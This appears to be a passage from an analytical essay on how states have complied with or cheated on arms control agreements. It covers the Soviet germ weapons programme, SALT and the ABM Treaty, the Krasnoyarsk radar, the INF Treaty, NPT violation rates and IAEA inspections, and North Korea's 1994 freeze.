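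Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too, and American intelligence gave them a reason to. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army passed false information about chemical and biological weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons programme. Most of Nixon's government did not know about the operation. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it in 1971, and it ended in the middle of that year, before the treaty was signed but only months before the Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

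Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 book, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that a false belief about American anthrax production may have led the Soviet Union to expand its own. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. None of the officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it, and it does not appear in the Central Committee papers he obtained. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

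Both judgements could be right, because a false report might have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the decision to have a programme. Soviet leaders also showed little interest in checking whether their suspicion was true. KGB officers told scientists that the Americans were doing the same work but offered no evidence, and Soviet intelligence never found a site doing it. In December 1991, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that visited former American germ weapons sites. He later wrote that he saw no sign of a programme, and that his superiors wanted a report that there was one.

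Institutional interests explain more of the record, especially how long the programme lasted. Brezhnev cared little about military questions and largely left them to the Defence Ministry. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the germ weapons programme for the General Staff until 1985, believed in the weapons, and genetic engineering gave him the reason he needed to expand a programme that some of his colleagues considered a failure. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons production, protected the programme afterwards. According to CISSM, by 1990 only Gorbachev and three other leaders knew everything about the programme, and military officials regularly lied to the rest of the leadership.

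But the missile industry had powerful patrons too, and Brezhnev accepted limits on missiles. He could expect the Americans to count his missile silos, but not to find a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine institute. Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to sign the germ weapons treaty for its propaganda value. He said the generals refused to give up their stocks but told the diplomats to sign anyway, because without international controls nobody would know. Shevchenko was a defector writing for an American audience, but his account fits what the government did.

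The prospect of inspections later changed Soviet behaviour. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing how to destroy its germ weapons, because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty seemed likely to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. It planned to destroy the stocks and the equipment for filling weapons within 18 months, but the Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, into 1990. The plan allowed research to continue, because the leadership meant to remove only what inspectors could most easily recognise and to keep work it could explain as defensive.

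### What SALT I and the ABM Treaty limited

The United States led in 1972, but not in the number of launchers. SALT I, formally a five-year interim agreement, gave the Soviet Union higher ceilings than the United States for both land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

| Limit under SALT I | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
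| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |
| All launchers, with the submarine limit fully used | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

The totals are lower than the sum of the first two rows because each side had to retire older land-based launchers before it could reach its maximum at sea. The Soviet figure for land-based launchers is an American estimate, because the agreement gave no number.

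The United States led in areas that SALT I did not limit. In 1970 it began deploying missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads, or MIRVs, each of which could strike a separate target. The Soviet Union did not test its first until 1973. The Americans also had several times as many long-range bombers and, in total, roughly twice as many nuclear warheads. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, quotes the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, assuring Nixon that the United States could keep ahead under the agreement because its technology "far outstrips the Soviet Union". Congress was less comfortable and asked that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers.

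The ABM Treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union had a working system around Moscow and was progressing quickly. American technology was better, but Congress did not want to pay for a large system. Maurer argues that the treaty limited Soviet deployment to the level Congress would fund, while American engineers kept testing new designs at a range in the Pacific.

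The two governments also shared an interest in the agreements. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both wanted to contain threats to their joint dominance, including the spread of nuclear weapons and growing independence among their allies. A Soviet government that wanted recognition as an equal had something to lose if the agreements failed.

### Keeping the limits and arguing about the clauses

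The Soviet Union largely kept to the launcher limits. It retired old land-based missiles as new submarines went to sea, and later dismantled older submarines to make room for newer ones. In early 1976 it fell behind schedule in dismantling some of the old launchers. It admitted this to the Americans before they complained, and finished the work a few months later.

The limits were well suited to monitoring by satellite. A missile silo takes many months to build and cannot move, and a satellite can photograph a missile submarine at its shipyard or base. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The two governments set up a commission in Geneva where their officials could raise doubts about compliance in private.

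A 1978 State Department report described several of these disputes. In 1973 the Americans noticed unfamiliar silos and feared that the Soviet Union was building extra launchers. The Soviet delegates said the silos were command posts, and later observation confirmed it. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw a Soviet air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles, which looked like a banned test of a missile defence. The activity stopped soon after the United States raised it. The Soviet Union complained that shelters the Americans had placed over their silos during construction blocked the view from above, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

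The most serious dispute concerned heavy missiles. SALT I banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States unilaterally defined it as anything significantly larger than the biggest light missile then in service. The Soviet Union never accepted this definition, and replaced many light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried six warheads. Critics in Washington called this cheating, but the State Department acknowledged that it broke no agreed rule. It was therefore substitution, like Japan's use of the gaps in the naval treaties.

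The disputes became harder to settle in the 1980s. The superpowers had signed a second agreement, SALT II, in 1979, and both said they would respect it even though the US Senate never ratified it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of introducing a second new type of land-based missile, when the agreement allowed only one, and of encoding test data that the Americans needed to check compliance. The Soviet Union answered that the missile was an improved version of an old one. In November 1986 the United States openly exceeded one of the SALT II limits, citing Soviet violations.

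### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 an American satellite found a huge radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was a far clearer violation than anything in the SALT disputes. The ABM Treaty, as published by the Office of the Historian, allowed each side to deploy new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". This limit was meant to prevent either side from preparing a nationwide missile defence. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, said the radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

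Some American experts feared that the radar would guide interceptors to protect Soviet missile fields. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a less alarming CIA report from June 1986, which was secret until 2000. The analysts thought the radar filled the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the planners had put it in the wrong place to save money and be near transport. The Soviet Union had therefore broken a central clause of the treaty mainly for convenience. A legal site would have given it the same warning at a higher cost.

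Soviet officials claimed the radar was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed, but they knew the claim was false. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Central Committee, wrote in a note later published by the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it faced inward. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov persuaded the leadership to let American congressmen visit, and they took more than 1,000 photographs.

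The following month Gorbachev offered to stop construction for a year, but the American secretary of state, George Shultz, insisted on dismantling the radar. Five senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, then suggested asking for something in return. In their memorandum, the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, they pointed out that the United States had built a large new radar of its own at Thule in Greenland, outside its national territory. The Americans replied that they were modernising a station that had been there before the treaty, a convenient reading that some American arms control specialists also doubted.

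In August 1988 a senior Soviet diplomat, Viktor Karpov, privately accepted over lunch that the radar was in the wrong place, according to an American account printed by the Office of the Historian. Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take it down without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the memorandum two years earlier. Demolition began in May 1990, and American and Soviet officials told the *Washington Post* that it was meant to clear the way for a treaty reducing strategic weapons (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990)).

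The United States discovered the radar years before it could have started operating, and it never did start. American pressure still took almost seven years to get it dismantled. The pressure succeeded once the Soviet leadership wanted a new agreement more than it wanted the radar. Western leaders had similar leverage over the germ weapons programme in 1990 and used it much more cautiously.

The United States, not the Soviet Union or Russia, eventually ended the ABM Treaty. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed it to develop and test new kinds of missile defence in space, a reading that several of the American negotiators rejected. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal so that the United States could build a national missile defence. Russia was by then much the weaker side, and it too would be free to build.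 But Putin called the decision a mistake, which suggests that Russia valued the limit on American defences more than its own freedom to expand.

### How much did satellites matter?

The Soviet Union cheated massively on the germ weapons treaty, where nobody could see violations, but kept to the missile limits in SALT I, which could be checked by satellite. This contrast is weaker evidence that monitoring deters cheating than it looks, because the two agreements also required very different things. The germ weapons treaty required the Soviet Union to abolish an existing programme. SALT I was shallow by the measure of Downs and colleagues, and it let the Soviet Union modernise the missiles it kept.

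SALT I also placed no limit on multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), the technology in which the Soviet Union was furthest behind. It began deploying its own in the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles could each carry more warheads. A halt to MIRV testing in 1972 would have been a real freeze, and a much better test of whether the Soviet Union would accept second place. But neither government wanted to stop the technology on terms the other could accept. The Americans had proposed a ban in 1970 that required on-site inspection, which they could expect Moscow to refuse. The Soviet counter-proposal would have banned production but not testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

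The good record on launchers was therefore due partly to generous terms and partly to satellites. The Politburo's 1986 plan is better evidence that monitoring had an effect, because the chance of inspection had changed while the treaty and the programme had not. Krasnoyarsk is evidence against relying on detection alone. Soviet planners must have known that satellites would find a 30-storey building, but they built it anyway, apparently trusting that a cover story would be enough.

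### The missile that broke an equal treaty

If second place causes cheating, a treaty with equal limits should be safer. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both sides from having any ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001.

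According to American intelligence, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the mid-2000s. The INF Treaty allowed a state to test sea-based missiles from a fixed launcher on land. American officials said that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test might have looked legal alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

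The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied that any such missile existed until American officials named it in 2017. It then said that the 9M729 was legal, and in January 2019 it showed journalists a launcher and said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres. By then NATO governments had endorsed the American finding. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is true, the American accusation was correct, but the Ukrainian officials are not neutral witnesses.

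The INF Treaty's equal limits did not prevent this violation, but they were less equal in practice than on paper. Maurer points out that the treaty did not limit air- and sea-launched missiles, in which the United States was stronger. Russian leaders also complained that China and other nearby countries could build the missiles Russia had given up. Russia therefore had reasons to feel disadvantaged by the treaty. The INF Treaty is thus an imperfect control case, but it shows that a state may cheat on a treaty that does not formally place it second.

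Russia could have left the INF Treaty openly, and in 2007 the chief of its General Staff had threatened to do so. Cheating had the advantage of keeping the United States bound while Russia built its missile. The Americans spent almost six years trying to bring Russia back into compliance before withdrawing on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later they tested a ground-launched cruise missile of their own, but by then Russia had deployed several battalions of the 9M729.

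## How often non-nuclear states have cheated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The cases so far involve a handful of great powers, too few to estimate a rate of cheating. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the largest freeze on record, provides a much bigger sample. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb by 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. About 185 other parties have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

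In return, the treaty offered them civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards disarmament. *Is the NPT unraveling?* explains that the negotiators had to include that promise because few people expected the other states to give up the bomb indefinitely while five kept theirs. The five have made relatively little progress towards disarmament. Argentina, which stayed out until 1995, called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*.

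The treaty favours the five nuclear-weapon states but treats all other members alike. That made it easier to accept, because many governments worried more about their neighbours than about the superpowers. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too (Kaplow 2014, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*).

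Many followers also had an ally to protect them. The treaty doesn't guarantee any state's security, but American allies could rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. After China's first test in 1964, several secret Japanese commissions studied nuclear options, and Japanese officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could push Japan towards a bomb. Kaplow describes how Japan eventually decided it was better off under American protection, and it ratified the treaty in 1976. A Japanese defence study in 1994 and 1995 rejected nuclear weapons again, partly because of the harm a collapse of the treaty system would do.

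India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. South Africa built a small arsenal, dismantled it and then joined the treaty in 1991. Argentina and Brazil ended their weapons programmes before they joined. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Who cheated

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the nuclear facilities of the treaty's non-nuclear members. These inspections and the related record-keeping are called safeguards. The agency's Board of Governors can formally find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It has done so for six states, which are the serious violators by that criterion.

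| State | What it did while a party | How others found out |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secretly enriched uranium and designed a bomb | Inspections after its defeat in 1991 |
| North Korea | Separated more plutonium than it declared | IAEA inspections in 1992 |
| Romania | Secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | A new government reported it in 1992 |
| Libya | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design on the black market | Western intelligence, before Libya gave up the programme in 2003 |
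| Iran | Secretly built an enrichment plant and experimented with undeclared uranium | An exiled opposition group named two sites in 2002 |
| Syria | Secretly built a reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 |

Routine inspections produced the first evidence of cheating in only one of the six cases, North Korea. In the others, it came from a war, a change of government, foreign intelligence or exiles.

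Most accounts treat the breaches by South Korea, Egypt and Taiwan as lesser ones, because all three did undeclared nuclear work but the IAEA's board never found them in non-compliance. South Korean scientists separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and South Korea disclosed both in 2004. Egypt failed to report small uranium experiments, which the IAEA described in 2005. The United States made Taiwan stop suspected weapons work in the 1970s and again in 1988.

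The line between the two groups is partly political. South Korea separated seven times as much plutonium as Romania, but the board only expressed concern. Romania's breach was no more serious than South Korea's, but its new government had asked for the inspection and had little to fear from the result. Kaplow notes that a finding of non-compliance is a political decision. *Enforcement*, a chapter of his later book, reports that violators are less likely to face costly punishment if they belong to many of the agreements in the wider nonproliferation regime.

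Kaplow instead counts every member that sought nuclear weapons, whatever the board decided, and finds nine. By this measure, South Korea and Taiwan are serious violators because both had weapons programmes in the 1970s, and so is Yugoslavia, which the board never cited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses a stricter list of seven, which includes South Korea and Yugoslavia but not Romania or Taiwan. South Korea is a borderline case on either list because it ratified the treaty only in 1975, when its programme was already under heavy American pressure.

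### From 3 per cent to 69 per cent

Six of the treaty's roughly 185 non-nuclear parties, or about 3 per cent, have violated it. But most of those parties are countries like Luxembourg and Tonga, which never considered building a bomb, so their compliance shows very little about how states behave when they are tempted to build one.

A better comparison uses only states that had shown some interest in nuclear weapons. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme since the late 1930s. Leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers and the three states that never joined the treaty gives 23.

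| Who counts as a cheat | Number | Share of about 185 parties | Share of 23 that explored a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the IAEA board found in non-compliance | 6 | 3% | 26% |
| Members that pursued weapons, on Baker's list | 7 | 4% | 30% |
| Members that sought weapons, on Kaplow's count | 9 | 5% | 39% |
| Kaplow's nine plus Egypt | 10 | 5% | 43% |

The rate of cheating depends far more on which states are counted than on how cheating is defined. Using the loosest definition instead of the strictest less than doubles the rate, while counting only the parties interested in nuclear weapons, instead of all parties, multiplies it by eight.

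The rate is higher still among states that have had a weapons programme. Apart from the five recognised powers, Kaplow counts 16 states with an active programme since 1968. Three never joined the treaty, and four others (Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Sweden) stopped before they joined. The other nine had a programme while they were members, so 69 per cent of the 13 that eventually joined cheated at some point. But this figure is too harsh a measure of the treaty, because it leaves out every state that might have started a programme but was deterred.

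The 23 interested states are the best of these groups for estimating how a tempted follower behaves, though some had lost interest before 1968. Between a quarter and two-fifths of them cheated. Counting refusals as well, as with the test ban, adds India, Pakistan and Israel, which stayed out of the treaty and built bombs. The total is then between nine and twelve of 26 states, or 35 to 46 per cent.

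No state has acquired a nuclear weapon while it was a party to the treaty. North Korea is the only state that cheated and later acquired one, and it openly withdrew from the treaty first. Uranium enrichment plants and reactors take years to build, which gave other governments time to discover most of the cheating states' programmes and respond with sanctions, threats, bombing or incentives.

### Did the treaty make a difference?

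In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the dispute over how much the treaty contributed to this. Optimists say that inspections make cheating riskier, and that membership gives a country's nuclear power industry a reason to argue for compliance. Pessimists say that states joined because they did not want a bomb anyway, and that a treaty without its own means of enforcement cannot make a frightened government comply.

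Researchers have tried to settle this statistically by comparing members with non-members. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu listed 13 such studies in their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's own study the most advanced attempt so far.

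The study compared country-years, each representing one country in one year. It estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty, then used that estimate and other characteristics to pair similar country-years in which one country was a member and the other was not. In a regression on the matched sample, the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it, a reduction of 83 per cent.

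Matching corrects for self-selection only as far as the data capture what governments want. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they could not measure every relevant factor, though their sensitivity tests suggest that a missing factor would need quite a large effect to reverse the direction of the result. But a leader's private wish for a bomb could have an effect that large, and leaders who want one try to hide it. CSIS concludes that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify from this kind of data, because nobody can assign countries to membership at random.

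Some countries also changed their minds after joining. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah, and the government that took power in the 1979 revolution inherited that commitment. A statistical model of why a state ratified will not explain much about the behaviour of a later government with different aims.

Scholars also disagree about which states had weapons programmes and when those programmes began and ended. With so few cases, recoding one or two can change a result. Even published summaries of a single dataset differ. Of the 31 countries, 17 launched weapons programmes according to one summary and 16 according to Bleek's, on another institute's website.

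The record probably misses more weapons programmes among treaty members than among non-members, because only members have to hide them. That would exaggerate the treaty's effect, as would any tendency for states that are determined to build weapons to stay out of the treaty. The true reduction is probably smaller than 83 per cent, though the evidence still favours some effect.

Kaplow looked instead at differences among members over time. He argues that some states will comply only if others do, and that they use the treaty's record to judge how many members are cheating. Compliance and violations should therefore each encourage more of the same. His statistical tests support this, and his book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) reports the same pattern. The 1990s fit the theory well. South Africa, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons early in the decade, 51 countries joined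 the treaty, and no country started a new weapons programme. But the Cold War had just ended, which reduced demand for nuclear weapons in several regions regardless of the treaty's record.

Some of the credit these studies give to the treaty may belong to the great powers. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on suppliers, buyers and the states that obstruct them, and that the United States and the Soviet Union closed off one route to the bomb by stopping suppliers from competing. Coe and Vaynman make a related argument, that the superpowers colluded to restrain their allies. American pressure explains the outcome in Taiwan and South Korea better than inspections do. Both depended on the United States for their defence, so L, the loss from being caught, was very high.

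### Iraq, missed and then wrongly accused

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. In 1981 Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq then put much more effort into enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors kept visiting the facilities it had declared and reported nothing wrong. Baker notes that some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Other governments learned how far the programme had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

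According to CSIS, Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. CSIS adds that experts have since concluded Iraq may have been less than a year from its first test. The uranium figure is misleading because almost all of it was foreign-supplied reactor fuel that Iraq had declared and inspectors had counted. Iraq's secret enrichment plants had produced very little. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to divert the declared fuel into a single bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but that might have been too late.

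Inspectors missed the secret plants because they had little means of looking for them. Each member gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and where it is held. Inspectors check the list by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and installing seals and cameras. They aim for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the removal of the most sensitive material. Until the 1990s, they checked that the list was correct but did not check whether it was complete.

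Baker reports several possible reasons why this gap was left, though he finds little documentary evidence for them. The negotiators may have assumed that national intelligence agencies would spot a secret plant, or that most countries could not build all the facilities they would need. They also seem to have thought that governments would never let foreigners search freely, and that inspectors had no good way to find hidden sites.

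In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, partly because Iraq had bought aluminium tubes that analysts thought were for centrifuges. Inspectors returned that November with much wider powers than they had in the 1980s. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

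The base rate of cheating affects how much to trust an accusation. Suppose an intelligence agency catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest states. If it examines all 185 parties and six are cheating, it will make about five correct accusations and nine false ones. If it examines only the 23 interested states, and they include all six cheats, it will still make about five correct accusations but only about one false one. Iraq was one of the 23 and had cheated before, so the suspicion was reasonable. The mistake was to give so little weight to what the inspectors found after they returned.

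### Inspections after 1991

The discovery of Iraq's programme changed how the IAEA worked. Between 1991 and 1993 its board confirmed that the agency had the right and the duty to check that a state's list of nuclear material was complete. The agency also started to use powers it had neglected. It required states to send it the designs of new facilities earlier, and it swabbed surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

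In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the older agreements. A state that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. If the state says it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors some other way.

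By 2021, 133 countries had concluded an Additional Protocol. Countries without one include Egypt and Syria, whose secret reactor the IAEA missed until Israel had destroyed it. Even where the protocol applies, inspectors often need others to tell them where to look. Baker found that they learn of suspect sites mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which he thinks are irreplaceable. Inspectors have also been slow to reach conclusions. In 2021 the IAEA was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities.

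### What Baker found, and what has happened since

Baker reviewed how often nuclear verification had failed to detect serious violations. Under the older agreements, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, Yugoslav weapons research, and suspicious purchases by South Korea. He found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applied. He also wrote that no state has ever tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility that inspectors were monitoring under the older agreements, but this is true only if Iraq's 1990 plan does not count as an attempt.

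The protocol's clean record is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Baker himself says, its ability to detect secret weapons work is "nearly untested." He knew of only one state, Iran, that had pursued weapons while a protocol applied, and of none that had tried to build or run a secret enrichment plant or reactor under those conditions. A system that caught only half of all attempts would still have an even chance of a perfect record after one attempt. The protocol may have deterred cheating, but most of the states that accepted it had no plans for a bomb.

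Detection also has to come in time. In Iran, inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, some of which other governments had told them about. When Baker wrote in 2023, nobody had established how long before the inspections the work had taken place. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that several undeclared sites had been part of a nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Inspectors took their samples in 2019 and 2020, more than fifteen years after that programme ended.

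Iran had mostly done this work before it first applied the protocol, at the end of 2003. The discovery therefore shows that inspectors can find old traces when they know where to look, but not that they would catch a new secret programme before it produced a bomb. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, so its conduct since then does not test the stronger system either. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States joined the attack later that month and struck again in February 2026.

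## Two capped nuclear programmes: North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015

Years before the attacks on Iran, the United States negotiated separate deals with two of the treaty's violators to try to stop them from building a bomb. The 1994 deal froze North Korea's plutonium plants, and the 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment. In return for economic benefits, both followers accepted tighter limits than other treaty members did. Both deals collapsed. North Korea cheated on the first while the United States was late in delivering what it had promised, and the United States left the second while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to its limits.

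### The freeze at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon had a small reactor that produced plutonium and a plant for separating it from the spent fuel. After inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium in 1992, North Korea refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel, and the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that this prevented inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and defused the crisis, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October.

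North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor, the separation plant, a fuel factory and two much larger, unfinished reactors. By common estimates, the three reactors together could have made enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. North Korea also left some 8,000 spent fuel rods in storage, which held enough plutonium for about five bombs.

IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously, sealed the equipment, and monitored the frozen plants around the clock with 15 cameras. They could do much less elsewhere in the country. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1998 that North Korea refused to allow environmental sampling at its other declared facilities. The *Agreed Framework* (1994), reprinted by "The World and Japan" Database, let North Korea put off full compliance with its inspection agreement until its promised new reactors were well advanced. The United States had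 stopped future plutonium production, but had accepted not knowing for years how much plutonium North Korea already had.

### What the United States delivered

The United States promised to arrange two modern reactors, of a type less suited to making bomb material, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments would also reduce trade barriers within three months and open offices in each other's capitals, and the United States would give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. Clinton promised the North Korean leader that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil (*US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, 1994).

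The United States, South Korea and Japan set up an organisation called KEDO to carry out the deal, but Congress disliked the deal and provided little money for it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, oil shipments were irregular for the first three years because KEDO could not always pay for them. *Senate Hearing 105-652* records that KEDO had fallen $47 million into debt. By July 1999 it had still delivered 1.9 million tons of oil, most of what the schedule required.

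The reactors were much further behind. NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site* dates the main construction contract to 1999 and the first concrete to August 2002, only months before 2003, the target year for finishing the first reactor. KEDO did not expect to deliver the key nuclear parts until mid-2005. North Korea caused some of the delay. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea while returning to collect a reconnaissance team, and in 1998 it fired a rocket over Japan. Both incidents interrupted KEDO's work. The United States lifted some trade restrictions in 1995 and more in 2000, but the two governments never opened the planned liaison offices.

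### The uranium route

A state can also make a bomb from highly enriched uranium, which can be produced without a reactor. Centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the useful isotope, can run in an ordinary-looking building. In the late 1990s North Korea began a secret enrichment programme with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges.

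North Korea's secret enrichment programme for weapons was cheating rather than substitution, even though the freeze it had agreed to did not cover enrichment. The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to implement a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas renounced enrichment plants. It also kept North Korea in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows enrichment only for peaceful purposes and under inspection.

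In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, accused North Korean officials in Pyongyang of running a secret nuclear weapons programme. They called the accusation a "fabrication", but a more senior official, Kang Sok Ju, replied the next day (Los Angeles Times, *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*). Kelly said Kang admitted that the programme existed (Kerr 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*). North Korea has since denied several times that Kang admitted this (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Chronology*).

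In November 2002 the CIA said that North Korea was building a uranium enrichment plant that might be working by the middle of the decade. Some American experts doubted the intelligence. In *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005), the journalist Selig Harrison argued that the Bush administration had presented a worst case as fact, much as it had in Iraq, and had blurred the difference between making weapons-grade uranium and enriching to low levels. In March 2007 the blog Arms Control Wonk recalled that one reporter "couldn't find anyone who would really defend the intelligence".

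In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon with what it said were 2,000 working centrifuges. The American Prospect (2010) reported that the plant surprised many analysts. The Bush administration had therefore been right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, but it had probably exaggerated how far the work had got by 2002.

### How the freeze ended

KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November 2002. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was lifting the freeze and gave the suspension as its reason. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that over the next two weeks North Korean officials at Yongbyon cut the seals on the reactor, the spent fuel and the separation plant, disabled the cameras, and told the last two inspectors to leave.

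On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of this period in 1993. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February, and in April the Council expressed its "concern". North Korea then separated the plutonium from the stored fuel rods and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later.

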